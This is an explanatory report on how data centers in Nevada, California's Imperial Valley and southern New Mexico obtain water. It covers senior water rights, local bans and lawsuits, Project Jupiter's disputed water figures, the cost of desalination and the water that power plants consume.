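The tribe has the most senior rights on the Truckee. The Orr Ditch decree, issued by a federal court in 1944, gave its reservation about 30,000 acre-feet a year for irrigation, with a priority date of 1859. But the lake loses more than ten times that much to evaporation each year. In 1983 the US Supreme Court refused to let the federal government reopen the decree to claim more water for the fish. Nevada granted the tribe the river's remaining unallocated water in 1998, but this right is junior to most others and yields the most water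 in wet years.

The tribe can also object to groundwater pumping that takes water from the river. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the decree protects the tribe's irrigation rights from such pumping. The case concerned a basin that supplies part of the industrial center's water.

Treated wastewater is part of the Truckee's flow to the lake. When a household in Reno uses river water indoors, most of it returns to the river through the treatment plant. If the pipeline takes that water to a cooling tower instead, it evaporates and never reaches the lake. At full capacity, the pipeline could reduce the river's flow by 4,000 acre-feet a year unless someone releases other water to make up for it.

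That would lower Pyramid Lake, which covers roughly 180 square miles, by less than half an inch a year. But the loss would recur every year and would matter more in a drought, when the river is low. Boise State Public Radio reported one objection that "every drop that's pulled out of the river" is a drop that doesn't reach the lake. Steven Wadsworth, the tribe's chairman, raised the same concern about data centers in general in the station's *Why Tribes are concerned about the data center boom* (2025).

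Switch's *Regional Water Improvement Pipeline Project Commences* (2021) argues that the pipeline helps the lake by keeping nitrates out of the river. Reno and Sparks have paid fines for releasing too much nitrogen, so the benefit may be real. But the cities could have provided both cleaner water and more of it by paying for better treatment. The pipeline saves them much of that expense, while the tribe bears the risk of a lower flow.

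Tribal opposition has grown with the number of projects. In KUNR's *Northern Nevada tribes speak out against data centers* (2026), Autumn Harry, a tribal member and co-founder of the Water Over Data Alliance, questioned where new data centers in Storey County would get their water.

### Pauses, a county ban and a possible state law

Reno's council rejected a moratorium on data centers in 2025 but paused new applications in May 2026. Construction of the Keystone Data Center had begun six months before the pause. KUNR's *Data center boom in Northern Nevada sparks debate over water, power and policy* (2026) linked that project to concerns about large projects close to homes. The pause doesn't apply to the industrial center because it is in a different county.

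Henderson said in June 2026 that it would consider a 180-day pause to study air quality, heat and the location of data centers. Evaporative cooling was already banned, and the city did not list water among its concerns. Boulder City, also near Las Vegas, scheduled a November vote on whether to allow data centers on some city-owned land.

In August 2026, Nye County, west of Las Vegas, banned data centers in the groundwater basin around Pahrump, where the state has granted rights to more water than the basin can supply, according to Nevada Current's *Nye County totally bans data centers in over-appropriated water basin* (2026). The Kiowa County Press reported that the ban covered more than 500,000 acres and left the future of a project by Gigawatt Development Partners uncertain.

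Nye County banned data centers mainly because of water, but the ban applies even to a data center that would use almost none. A dry-cooled site could probably have met its needs by buying a small existing water right. The ban is therefore a political decision to exclude the industry, and a developer can't overcome it by changing the design.

Nevada has no statewide rule on data center cooling, and the legislature doesn't meet again until 2027. Wadsworth and Assemblymember Howard Watts have both suggested the Las Vegas ban as a model for the whole state. In the north, such a ban would stop new cooling towers from taking more water from the Truckee system. But if it had the same exemptions as the Las Vegas ban, existing towers could keep using the pipeline, and the wastewater they evaporate would still not reach Pyramid Lake.

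## The Imperial Valley

Farmers in California's Imperial Valley irrigate with some of the Colorado River's most secure water. A company that wants to build California's largest data center there has asked for about as much of that water as a 160-acre farm uses, and has offered to stop irrigating a farm of that size in exchange. The Imperial Irrigation District (IID) refused in May 2026, and the company sued.

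In the earlier example of prior appropriation, a factory got through a drought by buying a farm's old right. That is harder in the Imperial Valley, because the district holds the right and the farmers are its customers.

### The largest senior right on the river

The Imperial Irrigation District (IID) is a public agency that supplies the valley with electricity and untreated Colorado River water. A 1979 Supreme Court decree recognizes its right to as much as 2.6 million acre-feet a year, with a priority date of 1901. Its full entitlement is larger. In a 2003 settlement, IID agreed to limit itself to 3.1 million acre-feet a year, according to CEQAnet's *Imperial Irrigation District Equitable Distribution Plan*. That is 70% of California's normal share of the river and more than Arizona's entire share.

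The district passes some of this water to other agencies and leaves some in Lake Mead. The table comes from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approval of Calendar Year (CY) 2026 Colorado River Water Order*.

| IID's Colorado River water in 2026 | Acre-feet |
|---|---|
| Annual limit | 3,100,000 |
| Conserved water for other California users, including San Diego | −475,700 |
| Small older rights and other users | −11,500 |
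| Conserved water that IID may leave in Lake Mead | up to −192,360 |
| Approved for use in the district | 2,420,440 |

The data center would need 880 acre-feet a year, which the district uses in a little over three hours on average. That is less than 0.5% of the water IID may leave in Lake Mead this year, and about 0.1% of the up to 700,000 acre-feet it agreed to leave there from 2024 through 2026. One percent of the district's approved supply could serve 27 such data centers, totaling about 9 gigawatts.

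The Imperial Irrigation District has to supply any new customer within its limit on Colorado River water, because the Bureau of Reclamation doesn't let users exceed their approved amounts during a shortage. California's 440,000 acre-foot cut adds pressure from 2027.

The Imperial Irrigation District divides its supply among farms, drinking-water suppliers and industry. A farm's allotment per acre is half of its average past use plus a flat amount that is the same for every eligible acre. An industrial customer normally gets its average use over the last three years, so a new plant has no initial allotment. It has to apply under a separate policy for new projects and negotiate a supply agreement, which the district's elected board must approve.

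### A data center and five possible sources of water

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, led by the lawyer and developer Sebastian Rucci, plans a 330 MW data center of about 950,000 square feet. The 75-acre site is just outside the city of Imperial, next to a housing development. The company promises 100 permanent jobs and $28.7 million a year in taxes, according to Brennan's *This rural, California county approved a massive new data center* (2026).

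Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief*, filed on June 5, 2026, includes the company's water application and many of the Imperial Irrigation District's rules. The application equates 880 acre-feet a year with 750,000 gallons a day, but 750,000 gallons a day is 840 acre-feet a year. The 880 figure matches the company's estimate of annual water use on the farm it offered to retire, which is 160 acres at 5.5 acre-feet per acre.

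The company says only that the water is for industrial cooling. If the 330 MW includes overhead at a PUE of 1.2, the request implies a WUE of about 0.45 litres per kilowatt-hour. That is a quarter of the figure for full evaporation, which suggests partial evaporation, as in Project Blue's original plan. With hybrid cooling at 0.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, the data center would need about 290 acre-feet a year.

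The developer originally pledged not to use river water, Suzuki (2026) reports in *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River*. It spent eight months trying to get treated wastewater from the cities of Imperial and El Centro, and says it offered to pay for upgrades to their treatment plants. It would have sent the 87% of the wastewater it didn't need to the Salton Sea, a shrinking salt lake that receives the valley's drainage.

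Imperial withdrew in November 2025 and sued the next month over the project's exemption from environmental review. El Centro then announced that it had never made an agreement with any data center developer.

| Possible source | Acre-feet a year | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The 160-acre farm next to the site | 804 on average over ten years, 734 in 2025 | IID controls water saved by fallowing |
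| An idle 46-acre part of the site | 128, by the developer's estimate | The land has no history of water use |
| Two other farm parcels | 562 | IID bars direct transfers from farms to industry |
| IID's reserve for new non-farm projects | 18,620 | Environmental review and a board vote |
| Treated wastewater from the two cities | Enough for the whole project, under the original plan | Neither city has agreed to supply it |

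The developer's claim that retiring the farm would prevent any net increase in demand is almost right. The farm's average of 804 acre-feet is 76 short of the request, and the developer would cover the gap from the site's own parcels. But the 46-acre parcel uses no water now, so supplying it would create new demand.

Retiring the farm would also affect the Salton Sea, because some of the water that farmers apply to their fields drains into it, while water that evaporates from a cooling system doesn't. The lake could therefore receive less water even if the data center took no more from the river than the farm did. Replacing one farm would have a tiny effect, but the effect would grow if many data centers replaced farms this way.

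### The district's refusal

Tina Shields, IID's water manager, based the refusal mainly on Regulation 21, which bars new "small parcel" connections to the canals where a drinking-water main with enough capacity is within 300 feet. The city of Imperial has a main that close to the site. IID has an agreement with the state to reduce, where feasible, the number of homes and similar sites that receive untreated canal water.

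Shields also wrote that no water use was recorded at the canal gate for these parcels and that a planned pipeline would remove the connection. The city could ask IID for extra water if it wanted to serve the project. Her letter did not cite the drought or a water shortage.

The developer's best reply is that Regulation 21 doesn't apply, because IID's rules list industrial service separately from small parcel service. The regulation mostly addresses the safety of people who might drink canal water, which has little to do with cooling servers. It also isn't practical to send the developer to a city that is suing to stop the project.

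The developer's other evidence is weaker. It identified three properties inside the city that receive canal water even though mains run nearby. But its own exhibits indicate that farmers still irrigate at least two of them, and Regulation 21 restricts only new connections.

If a judge rejects IID's use of Regulation 21, the district may only have to reconsider the application. Its policy for new projects calls for checking that other agencies have properly assessed a project's environmental effects before the district approves a supply agreement.

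The data center also faces opposition from the board's chair, Karin Eugenio, who published an article against it in December 2025. At a candidate forum on May 9, 2026, eight days after Shields's letter, Eugenio said the district had "not been asked for water thus far". Eugenio wanted an environmental study first and expected the developer to find its own water because of the drought. A second application could therefore fail for reasons that weren't given in the first refusal.

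### Who owns the water

The farmer Michael Abatti fought IID over this question for years. In 2020 a California appeals court ruled that the district holds the water rights in trust for its users. Farmers' legal interest in those rights consists of a right to water service, as KXO Radio's *IID Responds* explains. The California Supreme Court declined to review the case, according to Coyote Gulch's *California Supreme Court refuses to review farmer Michael Abatti's case against IID* (2020), and the US Supreme Court later did the same.

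The Imperial Irrigation District (IID) holds the water right, so a data center company that buys a farm in the valley does not acquire a right to use the farm's water as it likes. This weakens the developer's claim to the water from its retired farm. California law treats water saved by fallowing as conserved and allows its transfer to a different use, and the developer points out that IID relies on this law to send water to coastal cities. But because IID holds the right, it has a good argument that it also decides where the conserved water goes.

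IID's fallowing policy gives it "total and absolute control" over water saved when a project takes land out of farming, although IID can make a separate agreement with a landowner. IID's policy for new projects lets applicants provide their own supply through conservation. The developer treats this as permission, but IID must approve the method and decides how much credit to give.

The developer has a stronger claim under another state law, which lets a landowner assign an allotment to someone else "for use within the district". The law doesn't explicitly require the recipient to be a farmer, but IID allows direct transfers only between users in the same category. The developer also cites an 1896 decision in which the US Supreme Court described an earlier version of the law as letting landowners sell surplus water.

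IID can argue that this law covers water that a district divides proportionally among landowners for irrigation. IID's distribution plan relies on a different section, which requires it to distribute water equitably among paying customers. The judge may have to decide whether the right to assign water applies to IID's allotments.

#### Pooling farm allotments

IID lets a farmer group several fields into a "farm unit" and use their combined allotment on any of them, even when the fields are miles apart. The developer wants the same treatment for its farm and the adjoining data center site. The comparison is reasonable because total deliveries would hardly change. But IID limits farm units to agricultural accounts, and the developer's plan would move water from farming to industry for as long as the data center operated.

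The district also runs a clearinghouse where users can offer spare water to others. Industrial customers can take part, but each transfer lasts only for the calendar year and creates no right to water in later years. IID could argue that a new plant without an allotment doesn't qualify. Even if the plant did qualify, few companies would build a data center that had to find a new water supply each year.

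### The duty to serve a new customer

IID's policy for new projects sets aside 25,000 acre-feet of water a year for non-farm projects and lists data centers as an eligible industrial use. In October 2025, 18,620 acre-feet remained, enough for 21 data centers like the one in Imperial. The lawsuit is therefore mainly about how much freedom the district has to choose among applicants and set their terms.

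The Abatti decision helps the developer. IID's earlier plan put farmers behind other users in a shortage, and the court required the district to treat all categories of users equitably. IID revised the plan after the court rulings became final (Imperial Irrigation District, 2022). The developer now argues that IID can't favor farmers over industry either.

That is a fair reading, but IID can treat users equitably without treating them identically. A farm with a long record of deliveries differs from a proposed data center that would need a fixed supply every year. Under IID's rules, an application also "does not in itself bind IID to serve, except under reasonable conditions". The district estimates that new projects could request up to 50,000 acre-feet a year over the next ten to twenty years, twice the original reserve, so it has a reason to be selective.

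The developer also objects to the price. It says farms pay $20 an acre-foot and existing industrial customers pay $85, while a large new industrial user could pay up to $1,109.74. California's Proposition 218 limits water fees to the cost of providing the service. The developer alleges that IID adopted the new rates without a cost study. IID would have to justify the rates in court.

Even if this claim succeeds, it may not make much difference to the project. At the highest rate, 880 acre-feet of water would cost just under $1 million a year, compared with about $200 million for electricity at the price assumed earlier for Phoenix.

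### Where the project stands

The water lawsuit was still pending in mid-October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (2026). In July, the county court dismissed a suit by the developer and Rucci because they had presented no admissible evidence (Fong, *Imperial County Superior Court dismisses data center lawsuit*, 2026). This was probably a different case, since Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026) still described the water suit as active in August.

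A separate ruling is now the larger obstacle. In April, the county's supervisors approved a merger of the site's parcels, which cleared the way for construction. In September, Judge L. Brooks Anderholt overturned that approval because the county had not first reviewed the environmental effects of the whole project (Suzuki, 2026, *Court overturns approval of Imperial County data center, orders environmental review*). The county must now prepare a full environmental impact report (Dodd, 2026, *Judge rules data center project must undergo full environmental review*).

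The county had already turned against the project and declared a 45-day moratorium on data centers in June. *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026) reports that the developer challenged the moratorium and the court found too little evidence of an immediate threat to justify an emergency measure. The ruling did not remove the need for an environmental review.

The developer had planned to start building in August 2026 and finish in about two years, so the project is already late. Winning the water case would not let construction begin, and it might not secure the water either, because IID can wait for the environmental review before signing a supply agreement.

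Dry cooling would remove almost all of the project's demand for water. Summers in the Imperial Valley are about as hot as in Phoenix, so the 8% loss estimated earlier would reduce the site's 275 MW of computing by about 22 MW on the hottest afternoons, unless the developer could buy more electricity from IID. The developer would no longer need IID's water for cooling, but it would still need IID's power.

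Water is therefore not a hard constraint on the project. The valley has far more than the data center needs, and the developer could build a version that needs very little. IID's senior rights protect its existing customers from drought, but they don't guarantee water to a new customer the district doesn't want to serve.

### California's 2026 water bills

California also tried to give cities and water suppliers more information about data centers. Assemblymember Diane Papan introduced two bills in 2026, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed her earlier disclosure bill in October 2025 (Office of Assemblymember Diane Papan, *Governor Vetoes Papan Bill to Track Data Center Water Use*, 2025).

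AB 2619 became law on September 21, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2619* (2026). Data center operators must report their water sources and their estimated or actual water use when they apply for or renew a business license or permit. LAist reports that they must do so under penalty of perjury. Urban water suppliers must also include data centers in their annual supply assessments and plans for shortages.

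The legislature also passed AB 2469 and sent it to Newsom. The bill would bar local governments from approving a new or expanded data center unless the developer discloses its water plans and pays the full cost of any new pipes, treatment or storage.

Neither bill caps water use or requires a supplier to serve a data center. They would have changed little in Imperial, where the developer had already disclosed its demand and offered to pay for treatment works. AB 2619 should matter more in cities that already have data centers but don't know how much water those centers use.

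## Project Jupiter in southern New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a 1,400-acre AI campus under construction at Santa Teresa, New Mexico, two miles north of the Mexican border and close to El Paso. Oracle and OpenAI will be its tenants, and investment could reach $165 billion, according to WNYC's *Worries over water*. Oracle is developing the campus with BorderPlex Digital Assets and plans to power it with up to 2.45 GW of on-site fuel cells (Oracle, 2026). That slightly exceeds the estimated capacity of all data centers now operating in Maricopa County.

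Project Jupiter's developers are buying water from a nearby sod farm, which the developer in the Imperial Valley was unable to do with a farm there. The sod farm's wells draw on an aquifer that is falling and that New Mexico has just promised to pump less. Published estimates of the campus's water use range from about 460 to 11 million gallons a day.

### The county's vote and the word "potable"

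Doña Ana County's commissioners approved the project 4–1 on September 19, 2025, about a month after most residents first heard of it. They authorized up to $165 billion in industrial revenue bonds, which create no debt for the county but exempt the developers from property tax for 30 years. In return, the developers promised the county $360 million in payments and committed $50 million to local water systems. Micaela Lara Cadena, a state representative who opposes the project, said the developers threatened to go elsewhere if the county didn't vote yes that day.

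The developers also promised to limit the campus's operational water use to an average of 20,000 gallons a day, with a peak of 60,000. The commissioners let their chairman finalize the contract after the vote. *Project Jupiter will use more water than previously disclosed* (Haussamen, 2026) found that by the time he signed it, the contract had grown from 359 pages to 1,583 and the limit applied only to "potable" water. Two commissioners had understood the limit to cover the whole campus, including its power plants.

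The cap therefore may not cover well water that doesn't meet drinking standards. The county could sue to undo the tax exemption if it believes the developers broke the agreement, but winning might also void the cap on drinking water.

In June 2026, the county's economic development director said the project had failed to submit quarterly job reports and environmental assessments that the county had requested (Salas, *Project Jupiter 'out of compliance' says Doña Ana County Commissioners and staff*, 2026). The same month, a judge dismissed a lawsuit over the project but allowed the plaintiffs to refile, and an open-government group filed its own suit (KSFR, *New Mexico judge dismisses Project Jupiter data center lawsuit*, 2026).

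### Where the water figures come from

In April 2026 the Office of the State Engineer, which regulates water rights in New Mexico, said the project would need nearly a million gallons of water a day. Haussamen (2026), in *Project Jupiter water use claim rankles opponents and supporters*, traced this figure to the office's general counsel, Nat Chakeres, who was describing the two gas-fired power plants then planned for the site. A project attorney had given Chakeres the number informally in conversation, without documents. Oracle confirmed that the power plants would use well water but did not confirm how much.

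Oracle dropped the gas turbines on April 27, less than three weeks after the figure became public, and switched to fuel cells, which generate electricity without combustion and need very little water. Oracle also had reasons besides water to change the plan. The State Land Office had denied five applications related to the project, some of them for its gas pipeline, and federal staff had objected to the pipeline developer's paperwork, according to ConstructConnect's *Project Spotlight*.

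*Project Jupiter's Water Use* (Pitcock, 2026) gives Oracle's figures for the new design. Each of the four buildings needs 2.5 million gallons to fill its cooling loop, and the fuel cells need 960,000 gallons, or about 11 million in total. After that, the systems would need about 168,000 gallons a year. The fill volume is plausible, because Masanet's upper estimate for sealed loops implies about 8 million gallons for 2 GW of computing.

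The claim of 11 million gallons a day seems to be a misreading of this one-time total. The public radio story gave 11 million gallons without a time period. AI Usage Global's *New Mexico community re-evaluates massive AI data center water use*, which appears to be an automated rewrite of that story, added "per day". That rate would equal 12,300 acre-feet a year, about five times the sod farm's water right. The daily figure is believable because a campus this size could use twice that much if it relied entirely on evaporative cooling.

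| Figure | Origin | What it covers | Acre-feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 gallons a day | County agreement | Drinking water, mainly for kitchens and restrooms | 22 a year |
| 7.5 million gallons a year | The Border Chronicle | Probably the same use, expressed per year | 23 a year |
| 2.5 million gallons | Project's online materials | Cooling loop of one building, sometimes reported as the total | 8, once |
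| 11 million gallons | Pitcock | Four cooling loops and the fuel cells | 34, once |
| 168,000 gallons a year | Pitcock | Topping up those systems | 0.5 a year |
| Nearly 1 million gallons a day | State engineer's office | Gas power plants that Oracle has since dropped | 1,100 a year |
| 11 million gallons a day | AI Usage Global | An apparent error | 12,300 a year |

Oracle says the project will use as much water as nine households, averaged over 15 years. That figure excludes water for construction and drinking. The drinking water alone would supply 73 households at Oracle's figure of 100,000 gallons each a year. Oracle also assumes that the cooling loops lose almost no water. If it replaced the loop water every five to ten years, as manufacturers recommended for Project Blue, it would need another 1 to 2 million gallons a year. Even with the drinking water and loop replacement included,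 the finished campus would use only about 30 acre-feet a year.

A Meta data center under construction in nearby El Paso will probably use far more water than Project Jupiter. The city expects the Meta center to average about 400,000 gallons a day and has allowed it up to 1.5 million.

Santa Teresa's climate also helps, because El Paso's peak design temperature is just low enough for dry coolers to supply 45°C coolant without chillers. Oracle has committed to cooling without evaporation but hasn't published how much electricity the cooling will use.

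### Construction water and the emergency well

Building the campus has taken far more water than filling its cooling loops will. In October 2025, the sod farm's owner, Santa Teresa Capital, asked the state to let it drill an emergency well. Some of its wells were failing, and it wrote that the remaining two couldn't supply both the farm and a "large-scale industrial project", which would suffer losses if construction were delayed. The state approved the well. Oracle's *Project Jupiter water facts* (2026) states that "we are not drilling any new wells for the project", which is accurate only in the sense that the farm's owner drilled the well.

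The new well pumped more than 103 million gallons (316 acre-feet) between April and August 20, 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *New Mexico Supreme Court Asked to Stop Illegal Water Use* (2026). That is more than nine times the initial fill and averages about 730,000 gallons a day if pumping began on April 1. Some of the water may have irrigated sod, so the project may have used less, but construction may still have used water almost as fast as the abandoned gas plants would have.

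The Center asked the state Supreme Court to declare the well's approval illegal, arguing that the state can skip the usual public notice and hearing only in a true emergency, such as the imminent loss of a crop. New Energy Economy, another environmental group, separately challenged the schedule for the power plant's air permit, arguing that it gave opponents too little time to examine the evidence. On August 23 the court paused both the use of the well for construction and the permit proceeding. The order on the well did not stop construction or the use of other water (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*).

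New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, supported both petitions and argued that state agencies had cut corners for the project (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico DOJ files support for Project Jupiter permit petitions*). The court unanimously rejected both on September 17, according to KUNM's *FRI* (2026). The dispute over the well therefore restricted the project's water for less than four weeks.

Electricity is causing a longer delay. In mid-October, Oracle had not started building the power plant because it was still waiting for the air permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). The developers had told the Supreme Court that state law required a decision by November 23 (Daily Lobo, 2026, *NM Supreme Court pauses key elements of Project Jupiter development*), but in early November they joined the state in asking to postpone the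 public hearing. The buildings finished so far had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality permit*). An Oracle official said in June that the computers could start running by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely.

### A falling aquifer and a promise to Texas

The campus gets its drinking water from the local utility system, whose main problem has been water quality. Water from the Camino Real Regional Utility Authority, which served Santa Teresa and Sunland Park, repeatedly exceeded the legal limit for arsenic over the past decade, according to The Border Chronicle's *As AI Data Centers Target the Water-Scarce Borderlands*. Doña Ana County cut ties with the authority in May 2025 and sued it, seeking penalties and arsenic monitoring.

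About 21,000 people live in the affected communities, according to *Project Jupiter*, a presentation by Maldonado, who opposes the campus. The developers' $50 million commitment comes to about $2,400 per resident. If the money fixes the arsenic problem, it could benefit residents more than the campus's use of 20,000 gallons of water a day harms them.

The well water comes from the Mesilla Basin aquifer, which the Rio Grande replenishes. Since 2000, the river has carried about 16% less water than its twentieth-century average, and its bed in southern New Mexico is dry for most of the year. Farmers have made up for this by pumping more groundwater. Between 2000 and 2015, the water level in wells fell from 10 feet below the surface to 25. Eusebio Ingol Blanco, a water engineer at New Mexico State University, says it is now dropping by more than one or two feet a year.

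Pumping groundwater near the Rio Grande can also lower the water table, so that more of the river seeps into the ground and less reaches Texas. Texas sued over this in 2013, and the US Supreme Court approved a settlement in May 2026. New Mexico must cut its groundwater depletion by 18,200 acre-feet a year within ten years, with half of the cut in the first five. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that this is 5% to 7% of current groundwater use in the lower Rio Grande. The state expects to make most of the cut by buying farmers' water rights, starting with more than $40 million in federal money. Both states can keep pumping groundwater under a new accounting system, according to the New Mexico Governor's Office's *U.S. Supreme Court approves Rio Grande Compact settlement agreement* (2026).

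New Mexico expects to retire about 9,200 acres of farmland, which would save roughly 2 acre-feet of water per acre. At that rate, offsetting the finished campus's 30 acre-feet would take about 15 acres. Offsetting the gas plants' water use would have taken about 560 acres, or 6% of the total reduction.

Cadena objects to putting groundwater to a new industrial use while the state pays farmers to stop irrigating. Elizabeth Anderson, the state engineer, replies that the project is only taking over an existing right and won't take water from farmers. Oracle says the sod farm's total use, including sales to the project, remains below historical levels.

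These replies don't fully answer the objection. The sod farm's right allows it to pump about 2,400 to 2,500 acre-feet a year, but it hasn't been using all of that, according to Colin Cox, a lawyer for the Center for Biological Diversity. Much of the unused part could be what Hockaday and Ormerod call "paper water". If the farm keeps irrigating as it does now and also sells water to the project, pumping will rise above its recent level but stay within the permit. The settlement requires New Mexico to reduce actual depletion, and pumping the unused part would make that harder. This was a serious concern with the gas plants, and it still matters during construction, but the completed campus would need very little well water.

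Oracle also says it will pay for a program that helps farmers irrigate more precisely, saving about 21 million gallons (64 acre-feet) a year in the Rio Grande watershed. If the program works, it would save about twice as much water as the finished campus uses, though it would take about five years to offset what the emergency well pumped by August.

### What desalination would cost

Parts of New Mexico have brackish water beneath their fresh groundwater. It is too salty to drink but much less salty than the sea. A state official told The Border Chronicle that there could be up to 650 trillion gallons of it, or about 2 billion acre-feet. Doña Ana County is considering a desalination plant, and BorderPlex supports developing the brackish water supply. El Paso already operates the world's largest inland desalination plant, which supplies about 5% of the city's water.

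Such plants use reverse osmosis, in which pumps force water through membranes that hold back the salt. The pumps have to overcome osmotic pressure, which increases as the remaining water gets saltier. If the groundwater contains 3 grams of salt per litre and the plant turns three-quarters of it into fresh water, the salt becomes four times as concentrated in the remaining quarter, and the osmotic pressure rises from about 2.5 bar to 10. An operating pressure of 15 bar would leave some margin.

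Raising a cubic metre of water to that pressure takes 0.42 kilowatt-hours. With pumps that are 80% efficient and a quarter of the water rejected as brine, the figure rises to 0.7 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre of fresh water. Lifting the groundwater 150 metres takes about another 0.7 kilowatt-hours. The total is roughly 1,700 kilowatt-hours per acre-foot, which costs about $120 at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

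Building the plant costs more than powering it. Because Santa Teresa is inland, a plant there would need disposal wells or evaporation ponds for its brine, which a coastal plant can return to the sea. If the wells, plant and brine disposal cost roughly $7,500 to $25,000 per acre-foot of annual capacity, repaying that over 30 years at 7% interest would add $600 to $2,000 to the cost of each acre-foot of water. With another $400 to $1,000 for operation, including electricity, desalinated water would cost about $1,000 to $3,000 per acre-foot.

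The table applies this range to a campus with a total power of 1 GW and a PUE of 1.2. The campus's electricity would cost about $613 million a year at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The last row scales the 30 acre-feet for the finished Project Jupiter to 1 GW.

| Cooling | Water (acre-feet a year) | Cost if all of it is desalinated | Share of electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full evaporation, WUE of 1.8 | 10,700 | $11–32 million | 2–5% |
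| Hybrid, WUE of 0.15 | 890 | $0.9–2.7 million | 0.1–0.4% |
| No evaporation | 12 | $12,000–36,000 | Less than 0.01% |

A developer could therefore afford to desalinate water even for full evaporative cooling. Desalination would use an average of 2 MW, while dry cooling in Phoenix's climate could use about 80 MW of a 1 GW campus's power on the hottest afternoons. The 1,100 acre-feet for Project Jupiter's gas plants would have cost $1.1 million to $3.3 million a year, so Oracle probably didn't abandon the plants because of the price of water alone.

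Geology could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Stacy Timmons of the New Mexico Bureau of Geology told The Border Chronicle that the state doesn't know with confidence how much brackish water is available near Santa Teresa. Pumping it out can cause some aquifers to collapse. Elsewhere, fresh water can seep into the salty layer as it empties, and near the Rio Grande the pumping could further reduce the river's flow. Brackish water connected to the river isn't really a new supply, and using it could make it harder to comply with the settlement with Texas.

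Building enough capacity would also take time. New Mexico set aside $40 million for desalination grants in 2025. On the same cost assumptions, that would pay for 1,600 to 5,300 acre-feet of annual capacity, at most half of what a 1 GW campus with full evaporative cooling needs.

### Offsets and moratoriums in other counties

Other New Mexico counties have begun to set their own conditions for data centers. Bernalillo County, which contains Albuquerque, passed a resolution that focuses on publicly funded projects. It calls for data centers to offset all their on-site water use and report how much water they use, according to Bean.

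As in the Willcox basin, the amount of farmland that must be retired to offset a data center's water use depends mostly on the cooling system. Meta's data center at Los Lunas, south of Albuquerque, uses an average of 213 acre-feet a year, mainly for cooling, according to slides that Chakeres showed legislators in August 2026. At 2 acre-feet per acre, offsetting that use would mean retiring about 107 acres. Offsetting a 1 GW campus with full evaporative cooling would take more than 5,000 acres, compared with about 6 acres for a 1 GW campus that used water at Project Jupiter's rate.

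Santa Fe and Socorro counties have each adopted a one-year moratorium on data centers. Raton, in the northeast, considered one and rejected it. Some state lawmakers have proposed a temporary statewide halt while New Mexico updates its environmental rules, according to Fierce Network's *Oracle does damage control after New Mexico data center backlash*.

Like Nye County's ban, a moratorium gives developers no reason to choose a design that saves water. An offset requirement gives them one, but Bernalillo County's covers only water used on site, so a campus that buys grid electricity would not have to offset the water that distant power plants evaporate to generate it.

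## The water behind the electricity

A data center that uses no water for cooling can still depend on it, because many of the power plants on the Southwest's grid evaporate water to generate electricity. Drought can make that water more expensive or harder to find. Drought also lowers the reservoirs behind Glen Canyon Dam and Hoover Dam, so the dams generate less power.

### Water per megawatt-hour

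Most large power plants boil water and use the steam to turn a turbine. Condensing the steam afterward releases heat, which the plants usually remove by evaporating other water in cooling towers. A plant's water use depends mainly on how much waste heat it produces per unit of electricity.

A nuclear plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so each kilowatt-hour of electricity comes with about two kilowatt-hours of waste heat. Evaporation takes 1.48 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of heat, so removing all the waste heat this way would take about 3 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity, or 780 gallons per megawatt-hour. A combined-cycle gas plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. If it turned 55% of the fuel's energy into electricity, lost 15% through the chimney and sent 30% to the condenser, it would need only about 0.8 litres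 per kilowatt-hour, or 210 gallons per megawatt-hour.

Real plants with cooling towers come fairly close to these figures. Most values in the table are medians from a 2011 review of published data by the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The two for Ocotillo, a gas plant in Tempe, come from APS, the utility that owns it. The battery figure assumes that 15% of the electricity is lost in charging and discharging.

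| Source of electricity | Gallons consumed per megawatt-hour | Acre-feet a year for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Old gas-fired steam units (Ocotillo, before 2019) | 900 | 24,200 |
| Coal, with cooling towers | 690 | 18,500 |
| Nuclear, with cooling towers | 670 | 18,000 |
| Combined-cycle gas, with cooling towers | 200 | 5,400 |
| New gas turbines with hybrid cooling (Ocotillo) | 140 | 3,800 |
| Batteries charged from solar panels | 31 | 820 |
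| Solar panels, mainly for washing | 26 | 700 |
| Combined-cycle gas, with dry cooling | 2 | 50 |
| Wind | Near zero | Near zero |

The last column assumes a constant supply of 1 GW, or 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, wet-cooled gas plants would consume 1.75 billion gallons a year, or about 5,400 acre-feet. A 1 GW campus with fully evaporative cooling would use another 10,700 acre-feet a year on site, so its power plants would account for a third of the total. If the campus used dry cooling, the power plants would account for nearly all of the total.

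SpaceX's proposed campus near Willcox is an extreme case. Supplying 6 GW from wet-cooled gas plants would consume about 32,000 acre-feet of water a year, while the county has proposed limiting routine water use at the site to 15 acre-feet a year.

Dry cooling also increases a data center's electricity use. The Water Resources Research Center warns that it may not reduce total water use if the power comes from plants that consume a lot of water. But dry cooling probably still saves water when it replaces full evaporation, which uses about 475 gallons per megawatt-hour of computing at a WUE of 1.8. If dry cooling needs an extra 0.1 megawatt-hour for the same computing, generating that takes 20 gallons at a wet-cooled gas plant or 67 at a nuclear plant.

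The warning applies better to hybrid cooling, which uses about 40 gallons per megawatt-hour at a WUE of 0.15. Switching from hybrid to dry cooling would save no water overall if it required another 0.06 megawatt-hours of nuclear or coal power for each megawatt-hour.

### Palo Verde and its wastewater

The Palo Verde nuclear plant has three 1,400 MW reactors in the desert about an hour west of Phoenix. There is no river or lake nearby, so the plant uses treated wastewater. Cities considered wastewater a nuisance when they agreed to supply it in 1973. AMWUA, which negotiated for them, recalls that energy investors offered $20 to $30 an acre-foot.

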